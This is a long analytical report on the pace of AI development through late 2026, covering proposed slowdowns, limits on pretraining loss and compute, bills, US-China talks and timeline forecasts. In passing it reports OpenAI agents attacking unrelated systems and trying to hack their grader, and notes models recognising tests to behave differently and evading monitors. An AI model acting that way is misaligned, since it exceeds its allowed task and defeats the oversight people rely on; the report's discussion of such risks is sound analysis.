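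Robotics draws more effort away from general models, because robots need their own data. Google DeepMind built Gemini Robotics, announced in March 2025, by further training its general model, Gemini 2.0, to control a robot's movements. Collecting examples of robots at work is slow and expensive, and the engineers who do it aren't improving the next general model. But the robot's understanding of language and images comes from the general model, so progress in general models still helps robotics.

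Scientific uses of AI can directly improve training. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from May 2025, has Gemini models propose programs, tests them automatically and builds on the best. It found new results in mathematics and a faster way to do one calculation in Gemini's own training, which cut training time by 1%. It also found a scheduling method that recovered on average 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. The savings are small, but a use of AI that helps train the next model is hard to count as a turn away from training.

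### Do applications replace training or pay for it?

So far, revenue has mostly paid for the companies' compute. Anthropic's annualised revenue of $65 billion in July was well above the nearly $40 billion a year it spends on compute and infrastructure. OpenAI's annualised revenue was a little over $40 billion, which fell short of its compute commitments for 2026, so it needed investors to cover the rest. Both companies increased their sales and their compute at the same time.

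That could change if money became scarce. Croucher argues that more selective investors could move capital towards applications that pay for themselves, and reports that Nvidia now promises to be "disciplined and selective" in supporting its customers. But a long crash could also, as Croucher acknowledges, cut off funding for promising start-ups, which build many of the applications.

MacCarthy and Klaus's argument is most convincing for a developer that is short of compute, has plenty of customers and expects little from its next model. In late 2026, the leading developers met the first two conditions but not the third. If customers spent less, a developer would have more chips to spare for training but less money to pay for them. It might then cut research to survive, with no growing applications business to turn to.

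## Deliberate limits on the pace of development

Developers could also slow down on purpose, even when they have the chips, money and customers to go faster. They would have to agree on what to limit, who checks compliance, and what to do about companies outside the agreement. Suppose three US developers promise not to train models beyond a certain level until they can monitor such models reliably, and independent inspectors at each company report any model that exceeds that level. A Chinese developer that made no such promise can carry on. Unless China joins the agreement, the three can hold back without falling behind only while their lead lasts.

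### The calls for a slowdown

Campaigners had called for a pause since at least 2023, but in September 2026 the calls came from the leading companies. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quoted Pachocki's view that no developer had solved alignment (making AI reliably act as people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Pachocki hoped developers would voluntarily slow down until they had common safety standards.

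*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) argued that developers must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next models. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

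Amodei's plan had three steps. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, as some banks do for government supervisors. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei did not want to halt training. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Current models show such behaviour, and he believed an extra year or two to study it could greatly reduce the risk.

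Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to admit outside evaluators too (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Anthropic's head of public policy went further, calling for a national law that would require testing and let the government block unsafe models, and for a ban on selling the most advanced chips to China. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already proposed regular risk reports and independent evaluation. Altman was more specific in November, hoping the field could agree on common limits based on pretraining loss, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

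### What the companies have done since

On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control: each company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee oversees everyone involved. The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on safety standards.

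The accord creates no legal duties and sets no limit on capability, though Trump called it morally binding. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

Anthropic went further on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, said that embedded evaluators had begun work at the company, and proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. According to Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Anthropic has also set itself two limits. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and it has delayed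 pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days instead of 14.

Suppose a developer finishes a stronger model every 90 days, and work on each model depends entirely on help from the one before. Adding one such wait of 14 days to each cycle would lengthen it to 104 days and slow progress by 13%. A wait of 60 to 90 days would slow progress by 40–50%. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait.

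OpenAI has done less to slow down but has published more data. In August, before Amodei's essay, it said it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns, but it was selling GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November. Pachocki published the company's pretraining losses and acknowledged that they would show competitors where OpenAI stood. Altman said that OpenAI would delay its first public share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions".

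### Would a slowdown help the developers' finances?

Some critics suspected that Amodei's essay was at least partly about market position. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said it made the case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Similar doubts apply to other supporters of the idea. OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors when Altman postponed its share sale, and Elon Musk, who endorsed Amodei's essay, rents data centres to Anthropic through xAI.

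A joint slowdown could help developers financially. Single training runs are a small part of their spending, so developers would benefit mainly by moving chips from experiments to paying customers without fear that a rival would use the time to get ahead. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each developer earned 3 instead of 2 when both held back.

A company may benefit from what its chief executive says even if that is not why he said it, and neither critic offers evidence of a financial motive. The timing gives the suspicion little support, since Amodei's first essay came almost eight weeks before the market falls of November, and Karpf notes that Anthropic had just had two profitable quarters. Slower progress could also hurt companies whose high valuations depend on future models. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading when Amodei announced the company's new limits, but they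 had already been recovering from a fall below their sale price, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the limits. Karpf's objection to letting a leading company set the pace does not depend on the company's motives.

### Limits on compute

Any limit leaves developers free to work on whatever it does not cover.

| Limit on | What inspectors would measure | Where developers could put their effort instead |
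|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Chips and hours in each training run | Better methods, or more compute for each answer |
| Pretraining loss | Prediction errors on a shared test text | Reinforcement learning |
| Tested capabilities | Scores of finished models | Abilities that nobody tests |
| Research compute | How each company divides its chips | More AI labour for each experiment |
| Early use of new models in research | Dates and access records | Research with the previous model |

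Training compute is the easiest of these to count, and lawmakers have used it most. California's law on frontier models applies to those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that such laws depended on stronger models coming from larger pretraining runs, just as developers were turning to reasoning. Pretraining did not stall, though some people expected it to at the time. The warning still applies because much of the later gain in capability came from reinforcement learning, and Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

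Even a complete ban on larger training runs would only cut the pace of progress roughly in half if methods kept improving as before. But methods might improve more slowly once runs stopped growing, in which case the ban would slow progress more.

### Pachocki's common limits

A limit on pretraining loss applies whether a developer lowers the loss with more chips, better methods or AI researchers, which is its main advantage over a limit on compute. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits for loss and other measurements, which none of them would pass until they had reached a specific safety milestone. One possible milestone is a replacement for today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Once they reached the milestone, developers would set the next limits in the same way.

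Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities when OpenAI's models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what those capabilities will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). At that level, a model typically gives the right next token a probability of about one half. At the rate Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured for the period since early 2026, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.70 to 0.68 in about seven weeks, compared with eleven months at the earlier rate. Developers would have to agree on tests and milestones well before a model reached that range.

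#### Comparing companies

Davidmanheim objects that the losses of different companies are not comparable, because Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If the first company's system divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the second's into 1,700, their average losses per token are 0.77 and 0.59. A limit of 0.70 would stop only the second company.

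Inspectors could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens and testing every model on the same secret text. They would also have to choose a text that did not favour one company's training data. Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think a competent third party could do this fairly easily (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). They note that Pachocki did not say who would judge compliance.

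#### Kaplan's objections

According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan welcomed the proposal but raised three objections. One is that loss does not measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, as with GPT-4o and o3. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

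Kaplan also thinks developers could, with almost no effort, make a model's loss look worse without making the model weaker. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 90%, which gives a loss of 0.11. If its developer flattens the probabilities so that the right token gets only 60%, the loss rises to 0.51, but the model's first choice is still correct. The developer could later reverse the change.

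Loss and accuracy can also diverge without any cheating. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that choosing the model with the lowest loss does not always select the most accurate one. For example, on a test with two answers to each question, a model that always gives the right answer 60% probability prefers the right answer every time but has a loss of 0.51. Another model gives the right answer 99% probability on nine questions out of ten and 40% on the tenth. It prefers the wrong answer a tenth of the time, yet its loss is only 0.10. This is a problem for a strict limit, but large falls in loss on varied text still deserve attention.

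Kaplan also objects that a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents. According to Lorica, Anthropic is also concerned that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. Anthropic's own six-week delay has the same weakness, since its researchers can keep improving their methods until pretraining starts.

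Kaplan wants developers to track the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, rather than rely on loss alone. Don't Worry About the Vase had complained a few days earlier that Anthropic preferred capability tests but had not named a concrete alternative. Kaplan's list partly answers that complaint, but a limit would still need a number for each measure.

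#### The AI Futures Project's analysis

Larsen and colleagues studied a simple version of the proposal, in which companies train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They think it would help, but less than other limits would. Existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build stronger AI despite the limit.

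They also show how hard it can be to define cheating. A model that never writes the letter Z would have an infinite loss on ordinary text, but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice that trick, but they might disagree about whether a company was cheating if it trained its models to predict several tokens at once, or used data that happened to make the loss worse. Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training code and datasets, and to retrain models briefly to check for hidden ability.

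Their other main worry is overhang, meaning progress that a developer has made but is not yet using. Suppose capability normally rises by 14 points a year and a limit cuts this to 7. After a year, models are 7 points below the old trend. If the limit then ends and developers return to the old trend in three months, capability rises by 10.5 points in that time, three times the usual pace. Thieves or leaks could also spread the unused methods to developers outside the agreement.

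Larsen and colleagues reply that an overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the faster progress that follows does more damage than the extra time prevents. Developers could also lift the limit gradually. Still, they would prefer to restrict the search for better pretraining methods as well as the training runs that use them.

### Limits on tested capabilities and on research

Developers could also pause work when a model fails a safety test. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, set out such a scheme before the recent calls. Under it, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses the related work and notifies the others, which also pause. They study the problem together and resume once they have adequate protections.

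Such a limit responds to the danger itself, and developers could keep improving models that pass the tests. But researchers have to know which abilities to test for, and Pachocki warns that they may not be testing for the next important ones. He also expects models to get better at recognising tests, which could lead them to behave differently than in real use. A company that tests only the models it is about to release can still use a dangerous, untested one in its own research.

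A limit on research compute would reduce that risk by slowing the search for new methods. Anthropic has proposed that companies publish how they divide their compute, how much of their AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee AI agents. It has released a first set of its own figures. Inspectors would still have to decide what counts as research. For example, an agent that writes training code uses inference, but it also helps build the next model.

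Halving a company's research compute would slow its search for better methods by about 27%, according to Greenblatt's formula. The company could cancel the effect by making its labour 1.8 times as productive, which is within the range of estimates for AI tools at Anthropic. When the limit ended, it could move the chips back to research almost immediately. A lasting slowdown would therefore probably need several limits together, so that developers could not shift their effort from one method to another.

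### Bills in Congress

No US federal law limited the pace of AI development in early December 2026. California and New York have laws on frontier AI, but these mainly require companies to publish information about safety. Amodei acknowledges that some useful voluntary agreements would need government support, partly because antitrust law can prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back a product.

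Members of Congress had put forward three major AI proposals by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how directly they could slow development.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would affect the pace of development mainly if the regulator blocked a particular model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. That could delay sales but would not necessarily stop the company from using the model in its own research.

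The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's proposals. It would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But it is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in March 2027, those measures would start in September 2028, two years after Amodei warned of serious danger within 6 to 12 months.

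Even March 2027 may be optimistic, because any bill that has not passed lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January, and its sponsors have to introduce it again. It then needs either the signature of Trump, who says AI companies should police themselves, or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Until at least mid-2027, developers' own commitments are therefore more likely than a federal law to slow them.

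### Talks between the United States and China

After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said both sides saw a need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, called for AI to stay under human control.

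The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement. None of these understandings limits training, research or capability, and the governments have not announced a date for an agreement that would. A channel for reporting incidents could still help them build trust, and a serious incident might make both more willing to accept limits.

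### Rivals, verification and lost benefits

Amodei rejects a complete pause because of rivals abroad. He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, so he wants to combine talks with strict controls on chip exports. The best Chinese open-weight model was about 93 days behind the best closed models in early December. If US developers stopped for six weeks and Chinese ones kept their pace, the gap would shrink to about 51 days, and a stop of more than three months would close it.

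However, Chinese developers might also slow down, because they learn from the methods and answers of stronger US models. A US pause would leave them less to copy, and their shortage of chips would make it harder to find new methods themselves. This argument is more convincing for a short pause than a long one, since a rival that has caught up can start to lead. Amodei's plan also relies on a coalition that many countries would have no part in designing. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that countries outside such a coalition are unlikely to cooperate with rules written by advanced economies.

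Limits on AI development are difficult to verify even within one country. Satellites can find a data centre but cannot show what its chips are doing. A site with the computing power of 700,000 H100 chips could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about four days, so inspectors would need access to the company's records. Embedded evaluators could have that access. But when METR studied Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was able to disclose the redactions and still publish its main conclusions. A rival asked to slow down because of those conclusions would have to trust METR, and no comparable evaluators work inside Chinese companies.

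Delay would also do harm, even if everyone complied. Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a future treatment would save 100,000 lives a year, getting it six months later would mean 50,000 more deaths. A slowdown would postpone discoveries that need better models, though businesses and scientists could keep learning to use the existing ones. Amodei accepts this harm because he thinks the added time would make a disaster much less likely. Nobody has measured how much less likely, so people who agree about the benefits of AI can still disagree about whether to delay it.

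## What forecasters expect, and why they disagree

Whether a deliberate slowdown is worthwhile depends partly on how soon very capable AI would arrive without one. Forecasts published in 2026 range from 2027 to the middle of the century. They differ partly because forecasters are predicting different events, and partly because they disagree about how AI progress works.

### The main forecasts

The AI Futures Project gives the earliest dates. In their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.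 Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the team member with the earliest dates, had given only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

*'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. An earlier Sentinel forecast had a median of 2039 for AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. It assumed no catastrophe and no slowdown imposed by governments or AI companies.

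The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. Between 20 April and 11 May, the institute polled AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in general forecasting. It asked about AI sold to the public that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI must outperform them on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks and cost at most five times as much to run as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

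The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that the milestone doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying the experts' medians to account for that gives about a 20% chance of arrival by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance would therefore reach 50% in the late 2050s.

### How much definitions and dates explain

A superhuman AI researcher is a narrower milestone than the panel's. A company could automate its own research before it had a product that could replace lawyers, accountants and managers at an acceptable price. The panel would also have to notice and agree that its milestone had been reached. These differences could easily account for several years of the gap between the forecasts.

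They do not account for most of the gap. Lifland and colleagues' other milestone is harder than the panel's in one respect, since it requires AI to beat top experts rather than only the 90th percentile. Yet the team gives it a 35–65% chance of being reached before 2028, while the panel's answers imply about a 20% chance of meeting the easier standard by 2039.

Asking about METR's time horizon avoids the problem of definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so reaching eight hours would take 2.4 doublings. The experts' date implies a doubling about every 20 months, much slower than even METR's original estimate of seven months.

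At nearly the same time, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) put the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, AI would be able to do eight-hour tasks within a year. The two groups' forecasts on this measure were therefore far apart before METR had studied Anthropic. Either the panel was implicitly forecasting a marked slowdown, or its members had not worked out what their dates implied.

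A newer poll would probably give earlier dates, but the panel's views have changed slowly. In mid-2025, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Nine months later, the experts' average had risen only from 7.86 to 8.06.

Forecasts also depend on what they assume about policy. Suppose a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 if nobody slows down, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it. The overall chance is then 35%. A long slowdown would have a larger effect on the expected date. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, not a prediction, action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

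#### From AI research to everything else

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what happens after AI automates AI research. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's evidence doesn't cover this. People who expect a long wait often accept that AI will speed up AI research, but think further progress will need data from fields such as law and management, where results are slow to check.

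Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects the next step to be quick, because a superhuman AI researcher could be used to build better AI. He puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slowed down. Tadepalli is right that faster progress at Anthropic is weak evidence about law or management, but a shortage of data from those fields might not hold AI back for decades, since a strong AI researcher might find ways to learn from less data.

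### Extending a trend or modelling its causes

The simplest forecasting method is to extend a trend until it reaches the level that a milestone seems to require. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, did this for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. They used coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes those engineers. Their method assumes that the uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate:

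time to milestone = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026 and would need to reach 20 for an automated coder, with the amount above 1 doubling every 5 months. That amount would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months would bring the date forward to November 2027. If the uplift in August 2026 was only 1.2, near the top of the range METR found in an earlier study, the date would move back to May 2029.

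The calculation is easy to check, but it assumes that whatever produced the trend will continue. A model that represents compute, human labour and AI's help with research separately can drop that assumption, because a forecaster can change any of these inputs and see how the forecast changes. But the forecaster has to estimate many more numbers.

Even people who share a model can disagree widely about those numbers. In August, the three team members' median dates for an automated coder were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. They disagreed much more about how late it could arrive. Kokotajlo thought there was a 90% chance of an automated coder by April 2030, while Lifland thought there was a 90% chance by October 2070. One reason for such late dates is that compute and human labour grow more slowly in later years in the AI Futures Project's model, so further progress takes much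 longer if AI has not automated research by then.

#### The November update

Lifland and colleagues applied several methods to the newest evidence. One method uses research taste, a researcher's skill at choosing which experiments to run.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
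| Extend the growth of automation in Anthropic's research | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only results that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly closely, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because most of the methods depend on data from Anthropic or on METR's interpretation of those data. An error in either would shift several dates in the same direction.

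The last method also shows how much a single estimate can matter. From METR's report, the team inferred that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. That figure corresponds to crediting AI with 80% of a doubling, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November 2026. Keeping only the runs in which it happened leaves those where AI speeds up research most sharply, and their median date is less than three months away.

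When a model gives a result less than a 4% chance, either the model or the measurement could be wrong. The team explored what might be wrong with the model but reached no firm conclusion. If the speed-up was 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times, which the team considered plausible for May. Requiring the model to match 1.2 times in May as well as 1.7 times in November already gives later dates, because it excludes some of the runs with the steepest growth.

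### If the growth of compute halves

The effect of these choices is clearest when a forecaster has to allow for slower growth in compute. By Genewein and colleagues' figures, chips and investment together multiply compute by 3.75 each year and better methods multiply its effect by 3, so effective compute grows about 11× a year. A milestone three years away at that pace needs about 1,400 times today's effective compute.

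If compute doubled half as often, growing 1.9× a year instead of 3.75×, the new date would depend on how the forecaster expects algorithmic efficiency to change.

| Assumption | Efficiency gain per year | Time to the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Capability keeps to its past trend regardless of compute | Not modelled | 3 years |
| Methods improve as fast as before | 3× | 4.1 years |
| Fewer experiments slow the search for methods | 2× | 5.4 years |
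| Efficiency growth halves along with compute | 1.7× | 6 years |
| AI researchers make up the whole loss | 5.8× | 3 years |

The first and last rows have the same date, but the forecaster in the first ignores the slowdown, while in the last AI has to speed up research enough to cancel it. That would be hard. After three years, research compute would be about a seventh of what it would otherwise have been, and by Greenblatt's formula a developer would then need about twelve times as much research labour as it would otherwise have had. Twelve times is close to the speed-up some Anthropic staff report from internal models, but far above Kwa's estimate of 2.5.

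The timing of the slowdown matters as much as its size. Developers have already ordered chips and started building data centres, so a shortage that begins in 2029 would not change a forecast for 2027, but it would have a large effect on forecasts for the 2030s. Compute cannot keep growing at its recent rate of 3.75× a year until 2050, because it would multiply about 60 trillion-fold. Anyone who expects a milestone around 2050 therefore has to assume that compute growth slows long before then.

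Investors and governments could slow AI progress sooner. Lifland and colleagues' August forecasts assumed that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, with no loss of funding or deliberate limits. Their November forecasts exclude only a deliberate slowdown, but none of the simple methods in the earlier table accounts for lenders, permits or share prices. The Forecasting Research Institute did not rule out any of these causes, so its panellists could allow for a financial crash, a war or a ban. The panel's dates are therefore a better guide to what will happen, and the AI Futures Project's dates are a better guide to what could happen if nobody intervened.

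### Scenarios for 2030

Unlike forecasts, which give odds or dates, scenarios describe what could happen without giving probabilities. The four scenarios in the *International AI Safety Report* come from *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper that does not represent the OECD's official views. As Bengio and colleagues present them in the report, each scenario assumes something different about the inputs to AI.

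| Path | AI in 2030 | What leads there |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Quickly does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with much human help | Larger training runs and better reasoning stop paying off, compute runs short, investment drops or no major new method appears |
| Slows | A useful assistant that can operate a computer but struggles to learn new skills | Shortages of hardware, data and energy limit growth, investors see lower returns, and reasoning methods work less well in new fields than hoped |
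| Continues | Does many month-long professional tasks under high-level human direction | Compute and data meet no serious limit before 2030, and developers overcome weaknesses such as poor learning on the job |
| Accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks and pursues broad goals on its own | Growth in compute continues or speeds up, researchers make breakthroughs, and AI contributes more and more to its own development |

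Bengio and colleagues consider it technically feasible for compute, data and methods to keep growing exponentially until around 2030. If that is right, a slowdown would depend less on an unavoidable shortage of these inputs than on whether larger models keep improving and investors keep paying for them.

The stalled path now describes something close to the present, since leading models succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a person 12 hours. At METR's newer rate, models would be able to do half of all month-long software tasks about 13 months from now, and even at its original rate they would get there before 2030. The third path is more demanding because it covers many professions and AI that deals with other people, but progress could now be slower than it has been recently and models could still reach the software part.

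Bengio and colleagues also describe a pilot study that asked forecasters how likely AI was to make as much progress in two years as it made from 2018 to 2024, a threefold speed-up. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. For comparison, METR estimated roughly a twofold speed-up for Anthropic.

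*AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK's Government Office for Science, groups five scenarios by whether AI progress slows, continues or takes off. The scenarios also vary in how widely people adopt AI, whether it replaces workers, how secure it is and how far countries cooperate. This makes them more useful for thinking about a change of direction than scenarios based on capability alone, because businesses could make far more use of AI even if the models improved slowly.

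### How earlier forecasts turned out

Recent forecasts of AI capabilities have mostly underestimated progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions, including Todd's own, with results over 18 months.

| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
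| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of tasks AI completes 80% of the time | About 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| A famous unsolved mathematics problem | About 2054 (AI researchers surveyed in December 2024) | OpenAI released an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 |

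Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters on both benchmarks, so the typical forecaster's error was even larger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks.

This record is weaker evidence against the panel's later dates than the number of misses suggests. Most of the misses in the table come from the same short period and share a cause. In early 2025, Todd did not know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. If progress had slowed, the same forecasts would have been too high. Forecasters have also done better on the wider economy, where most correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now. The panel's milestone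 covers every office occupation and sets a limit on cost, so it depends on more than benchmark scores.

Bold forecasts have often been too early. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and suggests reading "six months" as six to eighteen months. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one success among five settled predictions. The failures include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site chooses especially attention-grabbing predictions, and five are too few to estimate a general success rate.

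#### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed forecast of acceleration, has been fairly accurate, although its authors did much of the grading themselves. It described AI automating AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the measurable parts of the scenario had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August 2026, the estimate was 70–90%.

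The result depends on which measures are counted. A critic quoted in a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts objected that AI's help to developers had reached only 17% of the predicted level, and that the 65% mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. Revenue has since overtaken the scenario, which predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year at that point. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR's estimate is right, AI's effect on the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario's prediction about this effect, its most disputed, would then have gone from far behind schedule to ahead of it within a year.

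#### Forecasts of a slowdown

Predictions of slower growth in inputs have been more accurate than predictions of slower growth in capability. CSET correctly predicted in 2022 that the growth of training compute would slow, but capability gains later sped up. In late 2024, reports of a plateau identified a real problem with the returns from one training method, but other methods then produced faster progress.

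In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) lowered his odds that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028. He did so because AI could not yet complete eight-hour tasks half the time, which he had thought plausible by that point. He also thought it unlikely that AI would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028.

In May 2026, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had an 80% time horizon of just over three hours. METR now estimates that the 50% horizon doubles every three and a half months. If the 80% horizon grows at the same rate, it will reach a working month around the start of 2028. The outcome Greenblatt thought unlikely is now roughly on trend, provided that reliability on very long tasks improves as fast as it has on shorter ones.
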